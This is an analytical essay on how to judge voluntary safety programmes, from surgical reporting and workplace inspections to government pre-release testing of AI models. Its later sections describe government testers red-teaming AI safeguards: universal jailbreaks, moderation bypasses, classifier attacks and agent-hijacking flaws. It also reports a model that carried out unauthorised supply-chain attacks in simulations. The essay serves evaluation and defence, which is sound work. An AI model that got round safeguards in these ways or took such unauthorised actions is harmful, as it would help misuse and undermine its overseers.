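Participants were already improving by 0.5 points a year and non-participants by 0.2. If both trends continue for three more years and the programme does nothing, the participants' rate will fall from 11.0% to 9.5% and the non-participants' from 12.6% to 12.0%. Difference-in-differences would then estimate the programme's effect as (9.5 − 11.0) − (12.0 − 12.6) = −0.9 points, even though it had no effect.

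A statistical test of whether the earlier slopes differ can miss a divergence like this. If the margin of error on the difference in slopes is 0.4 points a year, the test would not detect these hospitals' difference of 0.3 points a year. Yet the false effect of 0.9 points is about 8% of participants' complication rate in the last year before joining, nearly as large as the biggest reduction in serious complications in Osborne's interval.

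The assumption is about what would have happened after the joining date if the hospital had not joined, so even perfectly parallel lines before that date would not prove it. Suppose a new head of surgery enrols a hospital in the programme and hires more nurses in the same month. The hospital's earlier results will look like those of its matches, and its later results will improve even if the programme is useless. The programme can also look worse than it is, if hospitals join when they expect trouble, such as the retirement of their best surgeons. If the slopes differ before joining, an evaluator can subtract that difference from the estimate, but this assumes that the difference would have continued.

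Finally, the evaluator has to work out how uncertain the estimate is. There were over a million patients, but only 789 hospitals decided whether to join, and results from the same hospital tend to resemble each other. In one version of their analysis, Ryan and colleagues ignored this resemblance and treated every year at every hospital as independent evidence. They had given the invented policy no effect and assigned it at random, but they still found a statistically significant effect in 17% of their simulations, when the correct rate is 5%. Allowing for repeated results from the same hospital brought the rate down to 4%.

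### Joining after a bad year

Hospitals that join after a bad year tend to improve even if the programme has no effect, because bad years are partly bad luck. This is called regression to the mean, and it also applies to companies that sign a pledge after a bad year.

Whether matching on the bad year works depends on the comparison hospital's normal complication rate. Suppose a hospital normally has complications in 10% of operations. One year it has 13%, its alarmed directors join the programme, and the next year it is back to 10%. The evaluator matches it with a non-participant that also had 13% in the bad year. If the non-participant's normal rate is also 10%, it returns to 10% too, and the estimated effect is correctly zero. But if it has 13% every year, difference-in-differences gives (10 − 13) − (13 − 13) = −3, which credits the programme with a 3-point improvement that would have happened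 anyway.

Matching can introduce this error. Suppose participants have a rate of 10% every year, non-participants average 14%, and the programme has no effect. An unmatched comparison correctly gives zero, because neither group's average changes. An evaluator who matches hospitals on their starting rates will keep only the non-participants that recorded about 10% last year. Many of them normally do worse and had a lucky year. If they average 13% the following year, the estimate is (10 − 10) − (13 − 10) = −3 percentage points, although nothing has changed at the participating hospitals.

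As a precaution, Ryan and colleagues matched hospitals on several years of results, because a hospital is unlikely to be equally lucky three years in a row. Another precaution is to check the plot for a sudden jump in participants' complications just before they joined.

Hall and colleagues also found that hospitals that started with worse results improved more, with a correlation of 0.834 for deaths and 0.652 for complications. The reports may have helped the hospitals that most needed them, but regression to the mean would produce a similar pattern, because hospitals with bad luck in the first year would tend to improve in the second. If results were entirely random and equally spread out in both years, the correlation would be about 0.71. Luck could therefore explain much of the pattern for complications. The correlation for deaths is too high for that, so hospitals' death rates probably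 also became less spread out. Poor performers may have been catching up, or the later figures may have been less noisy.

Luck is less likely to explain the average improvement across all 118 hospitals, because hospitals that started out lucky should get worse as the unlucky ones get better. Luck could explain the average only if many hospitals had joined after bad years. Hall and colleagues also found improvement among hospitals that had started with good results, which makes a general trend towards safer surgery more likely.

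### The defenders' replies

The College objected to both *JAMA* studies because they used billing records, which it called "inaccurate and inappropriate for measuring surgical complications". There is considerable support for this objection. Researchers who compared Medicare's hospital bills with the programme's records for 117,752 patients found that the bills included only 27% to 78% of the complications that the programme's reviewers had recorded, depending on the type. Between 48% and 84% of the complications in the bills did not appear in the reviewers' records.

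Errors like these can hide a real improvement. Suppose complications fall from 10 to 8 per 100 operations, and the billing records catch half of them but also contain 5 false ones per 100. The recorded number falls from 5 + 5 = 10 to 4 + 5 = 9, so a 20% improvement looks like 10%. Surgeons in the programme may also document complications more carefully, which could put more of them on the bill and hide more of the improvement. Osborne's team reduced the problem somewhat by counting a complication as serious only if the patient also had an unusually long stay. Etzioni's study counted only what happened in hospital, so it missed infections that appeared after patients went home, as many do.

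Billing errors cast much less doubt on the results for deaths, which are hard to miscode. But Clifford Ko, who directs the College's research on patient care, argues in MDedge's *ACS NSQIP hospitals steadily improve surgical outcomes* that few deaths are preventable and that complications leave far more room for improvement. The studies therefore have their best data on deaths, the outcome that the programme's defenders expect to change least. The programme's own records are more accurate than billing data, but they cover only hospitals that joined, and only from the date they joined.

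The College also said that hospitals tend to work on one complication at a time. If wound infections make up a tenth of a hospital's complications, halving them is valuable but reduces the total by only 5%. A study of total complications could easily miss a fall that small.

Another reply is that improvement takes time. *Improved surgical outcomes for ACS NSQIP hospitals over time* (Cohen, Liu and colleagues, 2016) followed participants for up to eight years. Among those with at least three years in the programme, between 69% and 79% had improved, depending on the outcome. Ko, a co-author, concluded that hospitals get better the longer they take part. But like the 2009 study, this one had no non-participants to compare with, so the gains may reflect improvements in surgery generally. Hospitals that benefited little may also have left before their eighth year. Etzioni's study should have been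 able to detect continuing gains among long-standing participants and found none, though it relied on the billing records that the College distrusts.

Researchers on both sides had interests in the outcome. Ko and Hall co-wrote both favourable studies. Dimick, senior author of the Osborne study, had a stake in a company that sells software for measuring hospital quality, and his hospital had left the programme.

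The two sides agree more on what the reports can achieve alone. Osborne's team suggested that hospitals may not have acted on their reports, or may have lacked the expertise to do so effectively. Donald Berwick, a specialist in healthcare improvement, praised both studies in an accompanying editorial but called information about performance "necessary but not sufficient" for change.

Montroy and colleagues tried to separate the effect of receiving the reports from the effect of acting on them. They combined 11 before-and-after studies covering 35 hospitals. Where hospitals only monitored their reports, the risk of infection near the surface of the wound fell by 19%, but the risk of deeper infection did not improve. Where hospitals also adopted specific measures against infection, such as new rules on antibiotics and keeping patients warm, the risk fell by 45% for surface infections and 40%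 for deeper ones.

These figures probably exaggerate the benefit of acting on the reports. Hospitals tend to work on the complication for which their latest report was worst, so some of the improvement will be regression to the mean. Hospitals whose efforts failed are also less likely to publish. Montroy and colleagues did not require the studies they combined to have a comparison group, and they did not test whether the difference between the two sets of hospitals could be due to chance.

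A comparison from Michigan is somewhat stronger. Sixteen hospitals there belonged to a regional group that worked together on improving surgery, and their complication rate fell from 10.7% to 9.7% over three years. The rate stayed at 12.4% at 126 hospitals outside Michigan that took part in the national programme. Both groups received reports, and reviewers recorded the complications in both. But most of the Michigan group were community hospitals, while the others were mainly teaching hospitals, so their complication rates might have followed different trends even without the collaboration.

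## Two randomised studies: workplace wellness and safety inspections

The Michigan hospitals might have improved faster than the others even if they had never worked together, and no adjustment of the records can rule that out. But if a random draw decides which organisations may join a programme, the winners and losers differ only by chance. In the equation that splits the observed gap into effect and selection, the selection term is then zero on average across all possible draws. It will not be exactly zero in any one draw, but quadrupling the number of organisations halves its typical size. The evaluator can also calculate how large a chance difference is likely to be, which nobody can do for a hidden difference between volunteers and refusers.

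A lottery usually decides who gets an offer, and those people then choose whether to accept. The evaluator therefore compares everyone who got the offer, whether or not they accepted, with everyone who did not get it, as with the Tox-Minus invitations. Dividing the difference by the share who accepted gives the effect on participants, provided that the offer has no effect on those who decline.

### The Illinois wellness programme

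Workplace wellness programmes, which encourage staff to have health checks and live more healthily, cover over 50 million American workers. Participation is usually voluntary, so it is hard to tell whether the programmes make people healthy or healthy people join them. In *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, Jones, Molitor and Reif (2019) set up a programme at the University of Illinois to find out.

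In July 2016 the researchers invited 12,459 employees to enrol in a study by completing a survey, and 4,834 did. They offered the programme to 3,300 of these, chosen at random, while the other 1,534 formed a control group that could not join. The programme started with a physical health check and a questionnaire about habits. Employees who completed both could take classes in subjects such as weight management or tai chi. They got paid time off and cash rewards of up to $350 in the first year. Before the programme began, the two groups differed noticeably on 2 of 34 recorded traits, about as many as chance would produce.

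Of those offered the programme, 56% completed the health check and questionnaire, which the researchers counted as taking part. Only 27% finished a class in the autumn and 22% in the spring.

Participants already differed from those who declined. In the 13 months before the programme they had spent $115 a month less on health care, when the average was $479. They were 9 percentage points more likely to have run in a local race, which 12% of the whole group had done, and they went to the campus gym about two more days a year. However, they were also more likely to have had some medical spending, had taken slightly more sick leave, and were less likely to work more than 50 hours a week. Participants therefore compared favourably on health costs but unfavourably on productivity, so whether the "better" candidates join can depend on which outcome the evaluator considers.

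The offer itself changed very little. After a year, employees offered the programme were spending $11 a month more on health care than the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers examined 42 outcomes and found significant effects on two: employees offered the programme were more likely to say they had ever had a health screening, and more likely to believe that management prioritised health and safety. Gym visits, sick leave and promotions did not change detectably, and neither did health spending over 30 months. With the most extreme bills capped, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on spending ran from a decrease of $34 a month per employee to an increase of $45.

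### How much of the benefit was selection

Jones and colleagues then set the control group aside and, as most evaluators have to, compared participants with people who had declined to take part. They did this among the 3,300 employees who were offered the programme, first without adjustment and then adjusting for traits that a statistical procedure picked from a long list, including past health and spending. The table shows these comparisons beside the estimates from the lottery, which use the same kind of adjustment to reduce noise. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

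| First-year outcome | Participants minus decliners | The same, adjusted | Effect on participants from the lottery (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health spending, dollars a month | −137 | −104 | +52 (−64 to +169) |
| Campus gym visits, days a year | +3.5 | +2.2 | +0.8 (−0.5 to +2.0) |
| Ran in the 2017 local races, percentage points | +5.9 | +2.4 | −1.1 (−3.3 to +1.1) |
| Left the job, percentage points | −8.0 | −6.3 | −2.3 (−5.6 to +1.0) |
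| Ever had a health screening, percentage points | +7.3 | +6.1 | +5.6 (+3.2 to +8.0) |
| Believes management gives priority to health and safety, percentage points | −0.4 | −0.7 | +7.7 (+3.6 to +11.8) |

An employer with only the first column would conclude that the programme saved $137 per participant every month. Without adjustment, the lottery puts the effect at an extra cost of $18, so the gap divides as follows:

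−137 (observed gap) = +18 (effect on participants) − 155 (selection)

On these figures, selection accounts for the whole apparent saving, while adjustment removed only about a quarter of it. But the spending figures are noisy. The adjusted comparison lies just outside the lottery's 99% interval, but its own margin of error is wide, so the conflict between the two results is less decisive than it sounds. The results for running are more precise and support the same conclusion. Keen runners joined the programme, and they would have entered the races without it.

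Difference-in-differences would have come closer than adjustment to the lottery's results for both spending and gym visits. Participants spent $115 a month less than decliners before the programme and $137 less afterwards, which gives an estimated effect of −137 − (−115) = −$22 a month. The same calculation for gym visits gives an extra 1.3 days a year. Adjustment probably did worse because one year's medical bills are a poor measure of a person's usual health, so adjusting for them corrects only part of a lasting difference between the groups, while subtraction removes all of it. This is a rough calculation on slightly different samples, and it worked because the gap between the groups was fairly stable.

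The last row of the table shows the opposite error, because the comparison with decliners missed an effect that was visible in the lottery results. Decliners had also received the offer, which alone may have persuaded them that management cared about health. Dividing the lottery effect by the share who accepted is therefore doubtful for this outcome. An offer alone may also have affected the plants that refused to join Tox-Minus.

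The simple comparison gives results similar to those of earlier studies, most of which compared people or firms that chose to take part with others that did not. Jones and colleagues collected 112 earlier estimates of how wellness programmes affect health spending and absence from work. Of these, 94 (84%) fall outside the 95% confidence intervals from their own study. A widely cited 2010 review by Baicker, Cutler and Song found that each dollar spent on wellness saved $3.27 in medical costs and $2.73 in absence costs. Song and Baicker later ran a trial that randomised whole worksites, and after 18 months they too found no effect on medical spending or employment outcomes.

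Selection is probably not the only reason for the disagreement, because the Illinois confidence intervals also exclude 21 of 22 earlier estimates from randomised trials, which should not have selection bias. Jones and colleagues suspect that disappointing results went unpublished. They estimate that studies without a statistically significant result were about a third as likely to be published as studies reporting significant savings. An evaluator who reads only published successes can therefore be misled even if every study was sound.

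The programme may have missed the people with most to gain, because more than 60% of the invited employees never enrolled, and they had higher medical costs than those who did. Other employers' programmes may work better. But a wellness programme could pay for itself without improving anyone's health, by attracting or keeping employees who are cheap to insure. Jones and colleagues calculate that raising the share of such employees by 4.3 percentage points would have covered the programme's cost. They found no sign that it kept staff from leaving, and could not test whether it attracted new ones.

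### Checking other methods against an experiment

Using an experiment to test other methods goes back to LaLonde's *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (1986). He took a job-training programme that had assigned places at random and replaced the experimental control group with people from general surveys. He then checked whether the standard statistical methods of the time would recover the experiment's estimate of the programme's effect.

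Imbens and Xu (2024) report in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* that training in the experiment raised yearly earnings by about $851 for women and $886 for men. The other methods mostly failed to reproduce these results. Their estimates varied widely, and many implied that training had greatly reduced earnings. The people in the replacement comparison groups were very different from those in the experiment. Men in the experiment had earned about $3,000 in 1975, compared with $14,000 in one survey and $19,000 in the other. LaLonde also tried modelling the decision to take part, as Innes and Sam later did for the 33/50 programme. These models came somewhat closer to the experimental results, but their estimates still varied a good deal with the choice of variables.

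In 1999 Dehejia and Wahba reached a much more hopeful conclusion from part of the same data. They kept only men with an extra year of earnings records and used propensity scores to discard survey members who did not resemble the trainees. Their estimates came close to the experimental estimate for these men, which was $1,794.

Later research supports a position between the two. Imbens and Xu find that modern methods tend to agree with one another when each kind of participant has similar non-participants. But the methods can all share a bias from traits that nobody recorded. Evaluators can check for bias with a placebo test, which estimates the programme's "effect" on something it cannot have changed, such as earnings before the training. An estimate that isn't close to zero is a warning. Even modern methods generally fail this test on the LaLonde data, so their close match with the experiment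 may be partly luck.

A placebo test checks whether participants and non-participants already differed before a programme began, so it requires earlier records but not random assignment. In Illinois, it would have shown that participants were spending $115 a month less on health care than non-participants before the programme existed. The comparison between signatories of the EU Code and non-signatories also fails this test, because signatories led by 11 points on transparency before they could sign.

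### Inspections that employers could not refuse

The wellness programme offered help that employees were free to ignore. California's workplace-safety regulator randomly chose businesses in dangerous industries for inspections between 1996 and 2006. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these businesses with 409 similar ones that the regulator had not chosen. All were single-site firms with at least ten employees.

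Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected firms relative to the others (95% confidence interval 2% to 18%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26% (8% to 51%). Levine (2012), in testimony to Congress under the same title, put the average firm's compensation costs at about $25,000 a year, which implies a saving of around $6,600, though anything from $2,000 to $13,000 would fit the data. He also reported signs that the lower injury rates lasted at least five years.

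The researchers found no harm to business, but they could not rule out a substantial loss of sales. The interval for sales runs from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%. The estimate for employment is more precise, with an interval from a fall of 0.5% to a rise of 5.8%, so any job losses were probably small.

The California study measured injuries using workers' compensation claims, because inspections do not change the incentives to record those. Employers must also keep a log of injuries, but inspectors often find it incomplete and order them to improve it. An inspection can therefore raise the number of injuries logged even if no more occur, which is called a detection effect. Levine notes that recorded injury rates at very large factories more than doubled in the late 1980s after the federal regulator imposed multimillion-dollar fines on a few of them for poor record-keeping.

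Levine called the study a randomised controlled trial, the "gold standard" of evaluation, but a US Department of Labor review classed it as non-experimental. The regulator had selected firms at random, but the researchers did not have the full list it drew from, so they found comparison firms by matching. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected firms they visited, and the comparison group may include selected firms that they skipped. The Department rated the evidence as moderate. That seems fair, although the study is stronger than most matched comparisons because firms could not volunteer and the two groups had similar injury levels and trends before the inspections.

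A larger study has a true control group. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) ranked hazardous workplaces by their injury rates. When a local office could not visit every workplace on its list, software randomly picked as many as the office could inspect. Employers did not know they were on the list until an inspector arrived. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports that among 13,251 workplaces, those picked at random for inspection had 3% fewer serious injuries over about four years than the rest. The p-value was 0.07, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

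That 3% understates the effect of an inspection, because many workplaces did not get what the lottery assigned. Johnson and colleagues found that inspectors had visited 78% of the chosen workplaces and 28% of the rest by the end of the fourth year after the draw. The lottery therefore changed whether a workplace was inspected in only about half of cases, so a 3% difference between the groups implies very roughly 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6% per inspection. The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9%. The study relied on employers' own injury reports. Inspections may raise the number reported by exposing poor record-keeping, or lower it by giving employers a reason to hide injuries. Together, the two studies are good evidence that compulsory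 inspections reduce injuries, probably by several per cent.

### Inspections that employers ask for

The effect of compulsory inspections may not carry over to AI developers that volunteer their models for testing by a government institute. The randomised estimates are averages over all kinds of hazardous workplaces, including many whose managers would never have invited an inspector. Johnson and colleagues calculate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending inspectors where they would prevent the most, so the benefit varies greatly between workplaces. The benefit to volunteers could be well below the average if firms invite inspectors mainly when they expect a clean report, or above it if they call for help with a problem they can't solve.

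Inspections also work differently when they are voluntary. OSHA's inspectors came unannounced and could issue fines, while a firm that invites an inspector can choose the date, limit what the inspector sees and decline to invite them again. But managers who asked for advice may be more willing to follow it, and staff may speak more openly to someone who cannot fine their employer.

Washington State offers both kinds of visit. According to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Injury Claims after Inspection* (2018), an inspection can lead to citations and fines. An employer can instead request a consultation, which brings no citation, although the employer must correct any violations found. Foley (2025), in *DOSH Compliance Effectiveness in Washington State, 2022-2023*, gives the average change in the rate of injury claims in the year after each kind of visit, over five years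 of data:

| | Fixed workplaces, such as factories | Other workplaces, such as building sites |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | −21.8% | −6.8% |
| Consultation at the employer's request | −21.3% | +13.8% |
| No visit | −1.2% | −3.1% |

At fixed workplaces, improvements were as large after consultations that employers requested as after inspections imposed on them. At other workplaces, claims rose after consultations, but few employers requested one and the results vary widely from year to year.

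None of these visits was assigned at random, so selection could make both inspections and consultations look more effective than they are. About two-thirds of the inspections in the latest year were unscheduled, and most unscheduled inspections follow complaints, reports of serious injuries or similar events. Claims would often have fallen after a bad year even without an inspection. This cannot be the whole explanation, because claims at fixed workplaces fell about as much after scheduled inspections. An employer who requests a consultation may already have decided to spend money on safety, in which case improvements attributed to the visit would have happened anyway. The equal figures for factories could therefore mean that consultations work as well as inspections or that they do nothing.

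The threat of punishment may matter. Claims at fixed workplaces fell by 24.7% after inspections that led to a citation and by 15.5% after those that did not. But inspectors issue citations where they find violations, and the cited workplaces had more to fix.

OSHA also runs the Voluntary Protection Programs for employers who want recognition. Members have injury rates far below their industries' averages, but Levine told Congress that this is not convincing evidence that the scheme works, because a below-average rate is a condition of joining and staying in. Comparing trends would also mislead. He imagined 100 firms with average injury rates that adopt the scheme's methods in the hope of joining, and supposed that the methods have no effect. Two years later, some firms will have fewer injuries by chance and others more. Only firms with low rates can join, so the members will appear to have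 improved since they adopted the methods. To avoid this error, an evaluator has to follow every firm that tried to qualify.

### From employees to organisations

The Illinois result, like the inspection results, cannot be assumed to hold for AI companies. An employee who joins a wellness programme only has to change personal habits. When a company signs a pledge, its managers commit engineers and sales staff who had no part in the decision and may have reasons to resist it. But a company can also instruct its staff to comply and pay them to do so, which might make its programme more effective than one that depends on willpower.

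Selection can also work in opposite directions. Employees with low medical costs joined the Illinois programme, but Responsible Care seems to have attracted firms that found it harder to cut pollution. Reputation probably matters more to companies than to employees, because companies can advertise that they have joined. Spillover is also more likely among companies. Only 3% of the Illinois control group said they had talked about the programme with colleagues, whereas AI developers read each other's safety frameworks and hire each other's staff.

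The small number of AI developers is a further obstacle, because a lottery balances large groups far more reliably than small ones. Suppose eight developers, four of them careful, agree to let a draw decide which four join a programme. In 34 of the 70 possible draws, or 49%, at least three of the careful developers land in the same group. The estimate would be right on average over all 70 draws, but the evaluator sees only one. With so few companies, a government would learn more by drawing lots for individual audits than for membership.

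## Government testing of AI models before release

UK AISI and CAISI do not draw lots to decide which AI models they test. They examine a model before release only if its developer agrees. UK AISI was testing models before release by February 2024, according to the progress reports that AISI publishes. The American programme began that August, when Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* gives the terms: the institute would have access to each company's major new models before and after release, and would suggest safety improvements together with its British counterpart. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the federal body that houses CAISI.)

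On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced, unreleased models. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. UK AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft on the same day, and had agreed a research partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025. *Our 2025 year in review*, by its then director Beaumont (2025), reports that UK AISI had tested more than 30 models, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere had committed to work with it under wider agreements with the British government.

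The institutes do two kinds of testing. Capability tests measure what a model could help someone do, such as break into a computer network. Developers often supply a version with weakened safeguards or none for these tests, so that the testers can see the model's full abilities. In safeguard tests, the testers pose as attackers and try to get forbidden help from the protected version. Safeguard tests can uncover flaws that the developer then fixes, while capability tests improve safety only if the developer responds to the results, for example by adding protections or delaying the release.

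### Few developers left to compare

The five developers with American agreements include the makers of Claude, GPT and Gemini, the strongest public models. Evaluators therefore have no similar company outside the agreements to show how these developers would behave without government testing. Meta and Amazon might serve as non-participants for comparison, since NIST named neither in its 2024 and 2026 announcements, but they are only two companies, and Meta has signed other pledges.

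Chinese developers are not good substitutes, although the institutes can test many of their models without an agreement because the weights are public. UK AISI has measured the hacking abilities of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro this way. Such tests give evaluators something close to a common measure of how dangerous a model could be, but they don't help compare safeguards, because anyone who downloads a model can easily remove its training to refuse harmful requests and turn off any monitoring. A comparison of Claude with DeepSeek would mostly measure the difference between closed and open models.

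For about 20 months, Anthropic and OpenAI had announced agreements with the American institute while Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had not. An evaluator could also compare how the two groups changed over that period. However, UK AISI was working with some of the later group by then, so those companies were not untested. The early group may also have signed because they were already more careful. Anthropic and OpenAI had the highest scores in the July 2025 AI Safety Index, but that was almost a year after they signed, and working with outside testers counts towards the score.

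The later agreements will not allow a good before-and-after comparison either. CAISI announced xAI's agreement a little over three months after the European Commission opened its investigation into manipulated sexual images connected with Grok. If xAI's record improves, some of the improvement may be regression to the mean, as with hospitals that joined the surgical programme after a bad year.

Spillover is another problem. UK AISI publishes its testing software and much of its research on safeguards, and developers that never take part can use both.

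### Flaws that testers found and developers fixed

The best evidence that testing works comes from tracing individual flaws instead of comparing companies. If a tester reports a flaw and the developer fixes it, the report clearly influenced the developer, though the developer might have found the flaw anyway.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how, in May 2025, UK AISI began attacking the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's products from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The testers worked on prototypes that the public could not use. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards in response to what the testers found, and they tried again. The two teams met about once a week through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August.

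UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. Some showed that OpenAI's product configuration let harmful material through without alerting the moderation system, and OpenAI changed the configuration. Others led OpenAI to retrain the programs that detect dangerous requests. OpenAI said that UK AISI considered the safeguards much stronger by the end. The testers could still defeat them, but only with sophisticated techniques that set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user who tried the same thing.

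OpenAI would probably have found some of these flaws itself. It reports more than 5,000 hours of testing in three other campaigns, and it also hired other outside testers. UK AISI had help that OpenAI could presumably have given its own staff. For example, UK AISI could read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and OpenAI had turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. But OpenAI singled out the tests of the complete product as especially useful, and a company whose teams each look after one part may easily miss flaws in how the parts fit together. It seems unlikely that OpenAI would have found them all by August.

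In the other case, Anthropic gave testers from both institutes early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, a system that detects and blocks attempts to get harmful help from Claude. The testers examined several versions before Anthropic released models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (Anthropic, 2025) describes one attack that worked on a wide range of harmful requests. Instead of blocking only that attack, Anthropic redesigned the system to address the underlying weakness. The company lists flaws found before and after release together, so the redesign may not have been finished when the models came out.

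Anthropic also pays members of the public to report flaws. It says this produces many varied reports, while specialist teams are better at finding complex flaws that require deep technical knowledge. If so, someone else would probably have reported the simpler weaknesses that the government testers found, but perhaps not the one that led to the redesign. That weakness also matters more, because a redesign can protect against attacks nobody has thought of yet.

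A flaw that outside testers find after release can be better evidence that the developer's own checks missed something. When testers report a flaw in a prototype, the developer is still looking and might have found it before release. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user, and later tested the released version. It found two flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites. OpenAI fixed both within one business day. Because the product was already on sale, the discovery shows that OpenAI's own checks had missed the flaws, although the fix came too late to count as a success for pre-release testing.

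Even then, OpenAI or an independent researcher might have found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent a month later. A tester's report usually gets a flaw fixed sooner. If a developer plans to release a model in 10 days and would have taken 30 to find a flaw itself, a report today spares users 20 days of exposure. If the developer would have found the flaw within a week, the report saves some staff time but does not make the released model safer.

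Developers could make it much easier to judge what government testers contribute by keeping a dated list of the flaws they had found before reading the testers' report. If the testers report 12 flaws and 9 are already on the list, they found at most 3 that the developer did not know about. This method would somewhat understate the testers' contribution if the developer knew where to look for some of the 9 only because of an earlier report.

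### How far to trust the accounts

These examples all come from the developers. OpenAI and Anthropic published their accounts on the same day, 12 September 2025. The institutes endorsed them, but AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and a statement from NIST mainly direct readers to the companies' posts. Most of the detail about the security improvements therefore comes from the two companies, which had something to gain from appearing open and responsive.

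Developers can also substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, *Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026). A company is more likely to publicise a flaw it fixed in a day than one it decided not to fix. The examples are good evidence that testing sometimes leads to fixes, but they cannot show how often it does.

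More recent evidence suggests that developers are getting better at finding flaws themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that one part of its automated search for ways around the model's safeguards used about 200,000 hours of graphics-chip time. The company's searches found new ways to get help with developing cyberattacks, and it added protections. Four private testing firms found no flaw that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* reports that OpenAI later told a committee of British MPs it had scrapped the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not refuse enough harmful requests and its alignment had not progressed enough. The company presented this as its own finding.

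But a developer's own tests can also give a more favourable picture than an outsider's. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI calls the model better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On 28 September 2026, 25 days after the release, UK AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both findings may be correct, since they come from different tests, but a government that relied on the system card would have seen the model more favourably.

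### A 40-fold difference between two models

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares the safeguards of two leading models released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. AISI's experts tested each model for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on many different harmful requests, in this case requests related to biological misuse. They needed 10 minutes to find one for the older model and more than 7 hours for the newer one, about 40 times as long.

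This has advantages as an outcome measure because one organisation made both measurements and tested how well the safeguards worked, rather than how well the developer had described them. UK AISI would have a common measure, which the studies of AI pledges lacked, if it could repeat the test on models from developers that refuse to work with it.

The 40-fold difference does not show how much of the improvement came from testing. UK AISI does not name the two models, and they may come from different developers. If so, the figure could reflect one company's greater caution as much as six months of progress. UK AISI found large differences even between models released at about the same time, and attributes them mainly to how much effort each company put into its defences. Companies that put more effort into their defences may also be more willing to have their models tested by government, which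 would be a selection effect. There is also no similar untested model to compare with.

The experts defeated the older model in 10 minutes because they could use a public method, whereas they had to invent one for the newer model. Any developer can read about a public method and block it, so some of the 40-fold difference may come from a fix that required no government help. Chance may also have affected the result, because the experts made only one attempt on each model. A lucky guess an hour into testing the newer model could have reduced the difference from 40-fold to 6-fold.

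The experts' skill may also have changed. A team that has spent another six months attacking AI models should be faster, which would make the newer safeguards look weaker than they are. Access also matters, because testers who know how a safeguard works can defeat it sooner. A fair comparison over time would need experts of equal skill with equal access.

An evaluator could avoid part of the difficulty by comparing safeguards within one model. UK AISI found that defences against biological misuse were often much stronger than defences against other kinds of misuse in the same model. If government testers had concentrated on biology, the evaluator could check whether those defences improved faster than the rest. Generally careful management would affect both sets of defences, since they belong to the same company. But developers have their own reasons to put biology first. The potential harm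 is enormous, and UK AISI points out that a developer can more easily block a kind of request that has few legitimate uses. The biological defences would therefore probably have improved faster even without government testing.

Using data from a public competition, UK AISI found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack. Ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation, so UK AISI ruled out the simple explanation that smarter models are naturally harder to trick. The institute also found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, including those with the strongest safeguards.

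### Why tested models may look more dangerous

Selection also happens within companies, because developers do not submit every model. In its 2025 report on its Gemini models, Google said that outside testing focused on the most capable models and had not covered the smaller, cheaper Flash models. UK AISI also concentrates on the industry's most capable models. Its director, Henry de Zoete, has written that it tests models representing "industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

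This is a sensible way to use scarce experts, but it makes testing look harmful in a simple comparison. Suppose that a company's most capable model would lead to 10 serious incidents a year without testing, and that testing prevents 3 of them. Its small model, which nobody tests, leads to 2. The tested model has 7 incidents and the untested one has 2, a gap that splits as follows (the figures are invented):

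+5 (observed gap) = −3 (effect of testing) + 8 (selection)

If developers submit every flagship model for government testing but no small models, researchers cannot match tested models with untested ones of similar ability. Comparing models from different years does not help much, because last year's flagship may be about as capable as this year's small model but has older safeguards.

The untested models may benefit from testing too. OpenAI says its work with UK AISI was not tied to an individual launch and covered safeguards used in both ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. If testers find a flaw in a monitoring system that several models share, the developer's fix protects all of them. Without the tests on the large model, the small model might have had 3 incidents instead of 2. If so, the comparison also leaves out part of the benefit of testing.

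CAISI has tested models that remain unreleased, and a bad result could be one reason a developer holds a model back. This might be the most valuable effect of testing, but a study of incidents involving released models would miss it, because it would include only models that passed or that the developer released anyway.

### The interruption of British testing in 2026

In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI. This could help researchers evaluate the effect of testing, because the developers did not choose which models went untested, just as Ohio's factories did not choose which of them received a letter.

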